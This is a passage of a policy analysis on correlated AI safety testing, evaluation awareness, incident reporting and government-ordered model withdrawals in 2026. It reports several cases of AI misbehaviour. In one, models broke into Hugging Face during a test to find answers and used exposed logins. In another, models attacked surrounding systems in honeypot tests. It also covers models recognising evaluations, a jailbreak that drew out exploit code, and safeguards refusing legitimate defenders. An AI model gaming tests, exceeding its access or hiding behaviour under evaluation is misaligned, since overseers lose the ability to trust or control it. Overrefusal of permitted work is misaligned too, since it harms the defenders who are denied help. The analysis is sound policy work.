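| Chance of missing at least one | 67% | 20% |
| Chance of missing all five | 0.03% | 20% |

The shared test is much better if a single dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, while independent tests are better if society could cope with one such model but not with five. If all five developers paused whenever one had a false alarm, as in Alaga and Schuett's plan, a shared test would also cut the chance of a mistaken joint pause from 23% to 5%.

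In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study why classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories, such as safe and dangerous) can all fail on the same case when they learn from the same data. Sometimes the cause is chance in training, and retraining with different random choices may fix it. Retraining won't help if the data contain nothing that would reveal the problem.

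Suppose 1% of dangerous behaviours are of an unusual kind, and a team builds a test from 100 randomly chosen examples of dangerous behaviour. There is a 37% chance that none of the examples is of that kind. If five teams each collect their own 100 examples, the chance that all five tests lack it is only 0.7%, the same as for a single test built from all 500 examples. In this case, tests miss the unusual kind because they have too few examples, so a shared test is dangerous only if it uses one team's examples instead of combining everyone's.

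### Which tests do developers share?

Developers still run many tests of their own, but they share some questions, some outside testers and some of the software.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all reported their models' results on virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The White House's classified hacking benchmark goes further by attaching a single government threshold to the result. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common system for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

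Developers also share outside testers. Five large developers have testing agreements with the US government, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also used METR. The British and American government institutes jointly tested models from the same two companies in late 2024. A tester with a poor method for drawing out models' abilities may underestimate every model it examines. A security failure at one tester could also affect several developers.

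Sharing the software that runs tests is usually less risky than sharing the questions, because two teams can use the same software to ask different questions. The UK's institute published its testing software, Inspect, in 2024, and others, including METR, have adopted it. A fault in Inspect could still distort several teams' results, but with many users, someone is also more likely to find it.

These examples show that developers' tests overlap, but not by how much, so the value of ρ for real safety tests is unknown.

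### Saturated and contaminated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. It is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data.

OpenAI faced both problems with ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra, the model whose hacking ability led OpenAI to pause some of its work, scored 100%. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Researchers had disclosed these flaws more recently, between June and August 2026 according to the benchmark's name.

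On the new test, Astra took control of the target software far more often than its predecessor while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so memorised answers can't explain all of its ability. OpenAI relied on expert-led tests as well as benchmarks. In those tests, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

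The replacement is an internal benchmark, so outsiders can't use it to compare Astra with a rival's model. It has only twenty questions, so a model that solved 18 of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. OpenAI will have to replace these questions too, as information about the flaws spreads online.

Saturation can make developers respond together even if their models differ. Many developers use easy tests to rule out danger, because a model that fails one probably can't do anything more dangerous. Once the leading models all pass, every developer that relies on the test loses this reassurance at about the same time. Each must then find a harder test or add safeguards in case its model is dangerous.

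The effect of contamination depends on what the test measures. Leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous abilities, which can cause false alarms, but safer than it is on a test of safeguards. For example, a model that has trained on the exact jailbreaks in a public test may refuse all of them but still comply with a new one. Widely used public tests are especially prone to contamination because people discuss them online and developers then collect those discussions as training data.

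### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have improved a great deal since then.

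Good test results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise the test, although recognising it doesn't prove that the model will behave worse elsewhere. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted a "honeypot", a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's explanation that Astra is better aligned may be the most likely one, but a model that had learned to spot honeypots would get the same score.

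If several developers use the same honeypots, their models could all learn to recognise them, and the developers would all become overconfident at the same time. Having a second tester use unfamiliar scenarios would be more useful than rerunning the same ones.

### Does algorithmic monoculture do harm?

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unexpected happens.

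In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates, in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm, and rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard way of describing noisy rankings. Suppose also that a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60% of the time.

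| | Both use their own rankings | Both use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the first hire | 7.14 | 7.36 |
| Average value of the second hire | 5.27 | 5.00 |
| Total | 12.41 | 12.36 |

When two firms hire from the same algorithm's ranking, the first hire is better but the second is worse, because the second firm must take the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If the second firm made its own ranking, it might correct the first firm's mistake. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

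The loss in this example is only 0.4%, and later work suggests that such losses have a limit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It reports that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller.

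Hedden and Raghavan also reject the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If firms have 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people will be left without one whether or not the firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, though sharing an algorithm may change which ten.

This defence doesn't carry over to safety tests. A capability threshold doesn't limit how many models can pass, so a shared test could pass every dangerous model or stop every safe one. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed line, a candidate would be more likely to find a job when firms used different algorithms, because each would give the candidate another chance. In safety testing, those extra chances would be a problem, because a dangerous model that failed one test could still pass a more lenient one.

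Hedden and Raghavan's argument about combining information is more relevant to AI. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates whose value firms could estimate only imperfectly. Firms hired better people when each had its own estimate than when they all shared one of the same quality. They did best with a shared estimate that averaged the separate ones. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building this "ensemble" may be too expensive in practice, because somebody still has to gather all the separate information.

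They give more weight to the objection that monoculture discourages exploration. In another simulation, people repeatedly chose between two options and always picked the one with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an early run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option for good. Separate groups were more likely to identify the better option because some kept trying it. Safety testers could make the same mistake if early results on a shared test suggested that some danger was negligible and everyone stopped looking for it.

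### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, as OpenAI does in its monitoring system. If different companies' models make similar mistakes, two AI checkers may give little more protection than one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which barely changed when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. But the method probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always say about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. Spiro detected no effect of the models' biases on human forecasters, but the test was too weak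 to rule one out.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when similar models trade with each other. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. This unexplained behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models. Coming from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation, so buying models from several companies may provide less variety than it seems. However, the sample was small, and the 21 pairs of models overlapped because they were drawn from only seven.

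Next, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. They gradually substituted AI traders for ones that bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders grew. The researchers then gave every AI trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders other than the market maker were AI models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

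The result shows that the same agreement between models can help or harm, depending on whether their shared information is right. It is weaker evidence of how often AI traders would be fooled in practice, because the commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, every trader received the commentary in every round, and real markets include people who might notice the error.

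Correlated errors don't necessarily create the feedback loop of a fire sale. In the financial market model in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk: A Unified Model* (Meng and Chen, 2026), traders with correlated signals make prices more volatile, but their errors amplify a crisis only if the AI systems' predictions also affect the values they are trying to predict. A shared safety test could likewise fail everywhere at once without being procyclical. A feedback loop could arise if developers trained their models to pass the test, because each round of training would make the next result less informative.

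### Should regulators keep their tests secret?

Bank regulators have long argued about how much of a shared test to reveal. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs stress tests to estimate how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession. It applies its own models to every bank, and since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each must hold.

Banks wanted to know more about the test, and their trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed with some of their complaints, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). She said the programme had limited transparency, results that varied unreasonably from year to year, and no meaningful way to appeal.

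The Federal Reserve (2025) responded by inviting comments on its models and proposing a regular process for disclosing them. Under the proposal, it would publish each year's draft scenarios by 15 October of the previous year and take comments for at least 30 days (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing*, 2025). Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed's board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026.

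The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging makes a single mistaken result less disruptive, but it slows the response to a real increase in risk.

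Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reforms, had compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) gives an example of banks gaming the test even when they knew less about it. In the late 2010s, some bought cheap short-term insurance against a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. This cut their projected losses by billions of dollars, but they couldn't have afforded to keep renewing the insurance once a real recession began.

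Disclosure could also lead banks to hold the same assets. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 10% of their value in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts a loss of only 6% on the second kind. A bank that moves $100 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its projected loss from $10 billion to $6 billion, although its real risk hasn't changed. If every bank does the same, they will all lose money when those loans go bad, and may try to sell them at the same time. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) warns of this concentration and of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Fed's models and neglect their own.

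Barr also expects public comments to weaken the test, because banks will object to anything that raises their requirements and keep quiet about risks the models underestimate. Developers commenting on a shared AI test would have the same incentive to complain about false alarms but not missed dangers. The final rules include one defence against gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. It is too early to tell whether Barr's other predictions will come true.

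*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that hiding the regulator's stress-test model from banks discourages gaming but can also discourage useful investment, because a bank may avoid a good project if it doesn't know how the regulator will judge it. The paper finds that secrecy can be the wrong policy if the regulator is very uncertain about the bank and can choose how high to set the passing standard. An AI developer facing a secret test might similarly hold back a safe model or make it refuse too many harmless requests.

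For AI, the questions probably need more protection than the method. A tester can explain what a test measures and how it scores answers without publishing the questions. Developers and outside experts could then criticise the method, while AI models would have less chance to memorise the answers. Disclosure is hard to reverse. Barr points out that the Fed can't "un-disclose" one of its models. Similarly, a tester can't remove published questions from everyone's training data.

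Secrecy also works only if the tester is independent. OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench protects against accidental contamination, but it can't prevent OpenAI from training a model to do well on it.

### Comparability or diversity?

A shared test makes it harder for a developer to pick a measure that makes its own model look good. It also helps developers apply competitor-adjustment clauses, because they can check whether a rival has crossed a threshold without comparing results from unrelated tests. Developers that share the cost can also afford a better test than each could build alone.

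Suppose a well-funded shared test misses 10% of dangerous models, while two cheaper tests miss 20% each. If a model has to pass both cheaper tests and their errors are independent, only 4% of dangerous models get through, so the cheaper pair is safer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get through, and the shared test is safer. The two approaches are equally safe at a correlation of 0.375.

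The cheaper pair would also stop more safe models. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and the errors are independent, a safe model has almost a 10% chance of failing at least one. Testers could stop fewer safe models by investigating a single failure before requiring a pause.

Having many tests increases the risk if developers can choose which one counts. If five independent tests each miss 20% of dangerous models, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of passing at least one. The extra tests protect the public only if developers can't ignore the ones their models fail.

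Shared tests are easiest to justify for comparing models and for dangers that testers already understand well. For unfamiliar dangers, a second team with its own data and methods is probably more useful than a small improvement to the shared test, because nobody knows in advance what that test leaves out.

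## What happens when an incident or an order leads to sudden restrictions?

A developer can choose when to run a safety test and plan for a bad result, but it has much less time to prepare for a security incident or a government order. AI companies faced both in the summer of 2026. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers within hours. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic started searching for similar incidents of its own.

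A sudden restriction can protect people before anyone fully understands the danger, but it can also take away a tool they need to protect themselves.

### How soon must a developer report an incident?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports based on the kind of harm, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each set one main deadline.

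| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
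| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | None set |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services | None set |

These deadlines require a developer to explain what happened and, in the EU, what it could do to put things right. They don't require it to stop a test or withdraw a model. The developer, its competitors or a regulator would decide separately on any wider restriction.

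The rules also cover different events. California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches applies whether or not anyone is injured. Nobody has reported injuries from the July break-ins, so they fit the European definition more easily than the Californian one.

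A report to a regulator may do little to warn other developers. California keeps incident reports out of its public records and will publish only a yearly summary, without names, starting in 2027. If OpenAI had told only Californian officials about its break-in, Anthropic might have learned nothing from it for months. OpenAI instead published an account that other companies could act on.

### What do others do with a report?

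Other developers can respond to a report by checking for the same problem or by stopping anything that might be affected. Their choice depends partly on how much information the report contains.

Suppose ten developers test their models' hacking abilities, and one of them reports only that a model escaped from a test. The other nine can't tell whether they have the same problem, so each stops its hacking tests for two weeks. Together they lose 126 days of testing. Now suppose the developer also names the faulty software in its report. Each of the nine spends a day checking for it, and the two that find it each take another week to replace it, which fixes the fault. The nine lose 23 days in total.

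Lost testing time matters because developers use these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. If every developer stopped testing but kept training, they would all know less about their newest models just when they had reason to worry about them.

Developers who don't know what went wrong have to guard against every possible cause. Similarly, lenders in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model demand more margin when they don't know why a price has fallen.

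A very short deadline would get a warning out sooner, but the warning would probably be vaguer. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, on 16 July, it didn't know whose models were responsible. OpenAI supplied that information five days later, in what it called preliminary findings, and added important details the following week.

### Anthropic's search

While taking an internal test of hacking ability without the usual safeguards, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. It paused some training and introduced strict controls on its research systems, accepting that they would slow its work. Hugging Face had already started to contain the intrusion when the two companies made contact, so the disclosure on 21 July was mostly useful to others.

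Two days later, Anthropic began examining records of its own hacking tests. By the end of that day it had found signs that some models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. The next day it identified the three incidents it later reported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment, had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told its models there was no connection, so they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

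The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic had reason to search all the runs because a competitor had just shown that such incidents could happen.

The search was also useful because Anthropic looked for any incident with the same outcome as OpenAI's, whatever the cause. OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used the open connection. A search for that flaw alone would have missed all three of Anthropic's incidents.

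This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company's report reducing harm elsewhere. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, and both could now repair the damage. Anthropic might eventually have found the incidents without the other company's report, but it had missed the earliest ones, from April, for about three months.

The restrictions seem to have done little harm. Two leading developers restricted their hacking tests or research systems within days of each other, which could have left both unsure what their models could do. But OpenAI had enough evidence by 6 August to conclude that Astra might be at its Critical level, so its controls can't have stopped such work for long. Neither company has reported any harm from the interruption. It is also unclear how many other developers responded. Anthropic encouraged them to carry out similar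 reviews, but they didn't have to, and a developer that found nothing might not announce it.

Others thought OpenAI should have said more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the incident. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used login details they found exposed online to get into a few accounts on other services. It had reported the software flaw to the software's maker, and this could help every other company using that software. It promised a full technical report after its investigation.

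Anthropic's dates also help show what the legal deadlines would mean in practice. If these incidents had been reportable in New York, the EU and California, and the reporting periods had begun when Anthropic identified them on 24 July, New York's report would have been due by 27 July, the EU's by 29 July (the deadline for a cybersecurity breach) and California's by 8 August. Anthropic told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. All three deadlines leave enough time for a basic investigation, although New York's barely does.

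A wave of searches can also create a false impression that things are getting worse. Three incidents that had happened over several months all became public on one day in July, because that was when Anthropic looked. A regulator that counted reports would have seen a sudden jump. If it had a rule that tightened restrictions whenever reports rose, each restriction might lead companies to search harder and report more, which would trigger another restriction. No regulator appears to have such a rule, but it would be procyclical even if the companies were becoming safer, and it would penalize those that searched most thoroughly.

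### Hugging Face's blocked defenders

The same intrusion also tested whether safeguards against hacking hinder defenders. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions, far too many for its staff to read quickly. It wanted to use an AI model to work out what had happened, which meant giving the model large amounts of real attack code.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first tried to analyze the incident with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. With AI's help, the team finished in hours an analysis it would normally expect to take days.

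Nobody has publicly established which providers were involved. Hugging Face referred to "models" and "providers" without naming any, while *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes a single unnamed model from a leading American company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security professionals, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's model was one of those that refused.

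If only one company's safeguards had blocked the work, Hugging Face could have tried another American company, but a defender may run out of options when several companies block the same kind of request. Suppose three providers each refuse half of all legitimate requests from investigators. If their reasons are unrelated, all three will refuse the same request one time in eight. But if all three look for the same signs of attack code, they will tend to refuse the same requests, and all three could refuse close to half the time.

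These were standing safeguards rather than a sudden response to the intrusion. Each company would have had them whether or not the others did, so developers were not reacting to one another. Anthropic had made one of its filters stricter two weeks earlier, as part of settling its dispute with the government over the June order, but there is no evidence that this filter was among those that stopped Hugging Face.

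The safeguards did some harm, because a team had to change tools during an emergency. They don't seem to have amplified the attack, because Hugging Face had already detected it and had a capable substitute that it could run itself. Using GLM 5.2 even had an advantage, since the attacker's data, including stolen passwords, never left the company's systems. The same refusals would have been much more serious for a hospital or small business without suitable computers and staff.

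Willison considers the episode the strongest case so far that unequal access to models makes software less secure. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, went further, arguing that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models would perform. He overlooks attackers who lack a good alternative or don't know how to run one. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let defenders work without asking permission. His company depends on open models, so it benefits from that conclusion, but its security team did have the problem it described.

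Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, and advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. A trusted-access programme could serve the same purpose, but only for companies that join in advance, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme after the emergency.

The intrusion also shows that safeguards can restrict defenders more than attackers. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals to measure their full hacking ability, so the attacking models did not have the restrictions that stopped the defenders. In this case, however, the attack came from a safety test.

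### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations for defending their software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

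The government's response took about a day, as these times (all US Eastern) show.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the finding |
| 12 June, early | Officials try for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one official |
| 12 June, 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
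| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written order |
| 12 June, about 10:00 p.m. | Customers lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports the official's account of the early talks and the company source's complaint that the 1 p.m. call came with no details of the threat. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and the source said officials hadn't objected. On either account, the company had less than a day's warning, and its customers had practically none.

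The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could therefore comply only by turning off both models for all customers.

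Officials had a case for acting quickly. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards might have been the first sign of a larger one. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

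The finding was less alarming than it first appeared. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including two from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to what the researchers had found. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask.

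Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. In its tests, at least eight other models from three developers could also produce Amazon's demonstration, including the ones that Fable 5's users fell back on. If officials had withdrawn every model that could do so, those users would have lost their substitutes too. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats, because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

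The order may also have had causes beyond one technical finding. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people saw it as a further attempt to punish Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. If the decision to restrict a model is partly political, other developers can't tell from their own test results whether they are likely to be next.

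### Amazon's part, and the cloud platforms'

Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS. Its researchers had also found the weakness.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon told Anthropic about the weakness first. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else, and they suggested speaking to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the weakness but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to restrict Fable 5. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

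Amazon's report set off the order, but it wasn't the only pressure on the government. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before the release of Fable 5. The agency and other officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos.

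The calls could be a small example of companies acting on the same signal, but what each company told officials isn't public. The companies may have confirmed Amazon's finding independently or just repeated it. Six calls about one report are much weaker evidence than six separate findings, and officials with only hours to decide would have struggled to tell which they had.

After the order, the cloud platforms mostly passed on Anthropic's decision. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the model for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the AWS status notice, puts the announcement at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant (GitHub, 2026). Google and Microsoft also sold access through their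 cloud services, and Anthropic had to arrange for both to restore it in July.

There is no sign that any platform independently decided to drop Anthropic or removed Anthropic's other models as a precaution. AWS and GitHub both told customers that those models were unaffected. The disruption therefore stayed within the limits of the order. A platform that feared the penalties for breaking export rules might have suspended everything from Anthropic until its lawyers were satisfied. If several had done so, customers would have lost their fallback as well.

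Customers who had bought access through different platforms were no better protected than those who had bought it directly, because they all depended on one company's permission to use one model. Buying the same model from two cloud providers protects against a failure at one provider, but not against the developer withdrawing the model.

### What did customers lose?

Anthropic said it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but they could use it for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. The Next Web reports that developers who were trying it out went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, a significant step down for those doing a lot of coding.

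Most users who lost access to Fable 5 went back to models they had been using the week before. The computers that ran those models were still in place, so rivals didn't have to absorb many new customers at once. Reports from the time describe lost access and frustration, but no wider failure of AI services. The outcome could have been worse if the order had come a year later, after companies had built Fable 5 into their products and developers had reassigned the computers that ran its predecessors to other models.

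Some losses may have been more serious. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that UK hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Fortune, 2026). It isn't clear how much work this interrupted. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost it for at least two weeks. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that the partial approval of 26 June covered roughly 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign partners had to wait longer.

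The government wanted to stop attackers from using Anthropic's technology, but its order also took a strong defensive tool away from organisations the government trusted. If attackers had exploited flaws that those organisations would otherwise have found and fixed, the order would have added to the harm it was meant to prevent. Nobody has reported such an attack. The order named only the two new models, so some of these organisations may still have had the version of Mythos that Anthropic released in April.

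The evidence doesn't show that a shared response amplified harm in June. The order applied to one developer, and its customers all lost access at once because they depended on the same model. They didn't set off further withdrawals by moving elsewhere. It is harder to say whether the order reduced harm. Anthropic used the time to build a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but if older models could already do the same things, attackers lost very little. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

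There is also no good evidence that customers left permanently. In the week of the order, Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, but Fortune (2026) reports that demand for Chinese models there had already overtaken demand for American ones. In data from 70,000 companies, Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of business spending on Anthropic's models in August. Wright (2026), in *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*, attributes this mainly to its price.

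The order may have had more effect on how companies plan. After the models returned, Fortune (2026) reported that customers saw a need for fallbacks and that many more American businesses were talking about open models. Fallbacks would make the next withdrawal less disruptive. But if most customers chose the same one, they could overload it by switching to it at once, or find that it had the same weakness as the model they had lost.

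The episode also led Anthropic to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first of these. Such a scale could have given officials a reason to ask for a repair instead of a withdrawal. But more companies and governments would also react to the same score, including when it was wrong.

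### When several governments restrict the same product

Governments have sometimes restricted one AI product within days of each other. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly became popular worldwide. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data because the authority was dissatisfied with the company's answers about what data it collected. Over the following week, Taiwan and Australia banned the product from government devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked it on theirs.

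These governments were all worried about where users' data would go, and some probably acted more readily because others had. But most of the restrictions applied only to officials, who could use other tools. Anyone could also download DeepSeek's model and run it without sending data to China. The bans may have protected some government information, and there is no evidence that they increased the privacy risk for anyone else.

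A year later, three governments blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, within days of each other. People had been using it to create sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. In mid-January, the social network X, where many of the images appeared, announced limits on Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. All three countries had restored access by early February.

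In this case, a shared response probably reduced harm. Every block added to the pressure on xAI to change the product, and no one has shown that any of them made the images more common elsewhere. Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general had also opened investigations, so the blocks were not the only source of pressure. The blocks also left people who used Grok for ordinary purposes without it for up to three weeks, though they had plenty of other chatbots to choose from.

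Grok's users could switch easily because the governments objected to only one company's product. Switching would have been harder if the same evidence had led governments to block every chatbot that could edit photographs. They would then have removed the alternatives along with Grok, as Anthropic feared the US government might do to AI models in June.

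## How should AI safety triggers be designed?

Bank regulators couldn't stop firms from seeing the same signals, so they made firms prepare earlier and softened some of the responses. Mehta proposes how governments could do something similar for AI. The plan is untested and its thresholds are only illustrations, but it is detailed enough to show which banking ideas might suit AI and which could backfire.

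### Getting a warning to the right people

Mehta's plan covers the models that developers use inside their own companies, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

It begins with a reporting system in which "finders", such as a developer's test team or an independent researcher, report dangerous abilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's behaviour. A government coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends each to "defenders" who specialise in that threat. The defenders have already agreed what to do, such as disconnecting a model from the network, and they work independently of the developer that sent the report.

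The coordinator can also spot patterns that no single developer can see. It would raise an alarm if the same kind of jailbreak worked on two developers' models within a set period, or if several developers crossed a declared threshold at about the same time.

Such a system can share only what someone has noticed. It could have shared OpenAI's findings about the Hugging Face break-in, but not Anthropic's incidents from April, which Anthropic did not notice until July.

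Mehta proposes that two parts of the US Commerce Department share the coordinator's job. Neither has the legal power to require such reports, so the system would start as a voluntary trial.

### Three measures of how much protection a model needs

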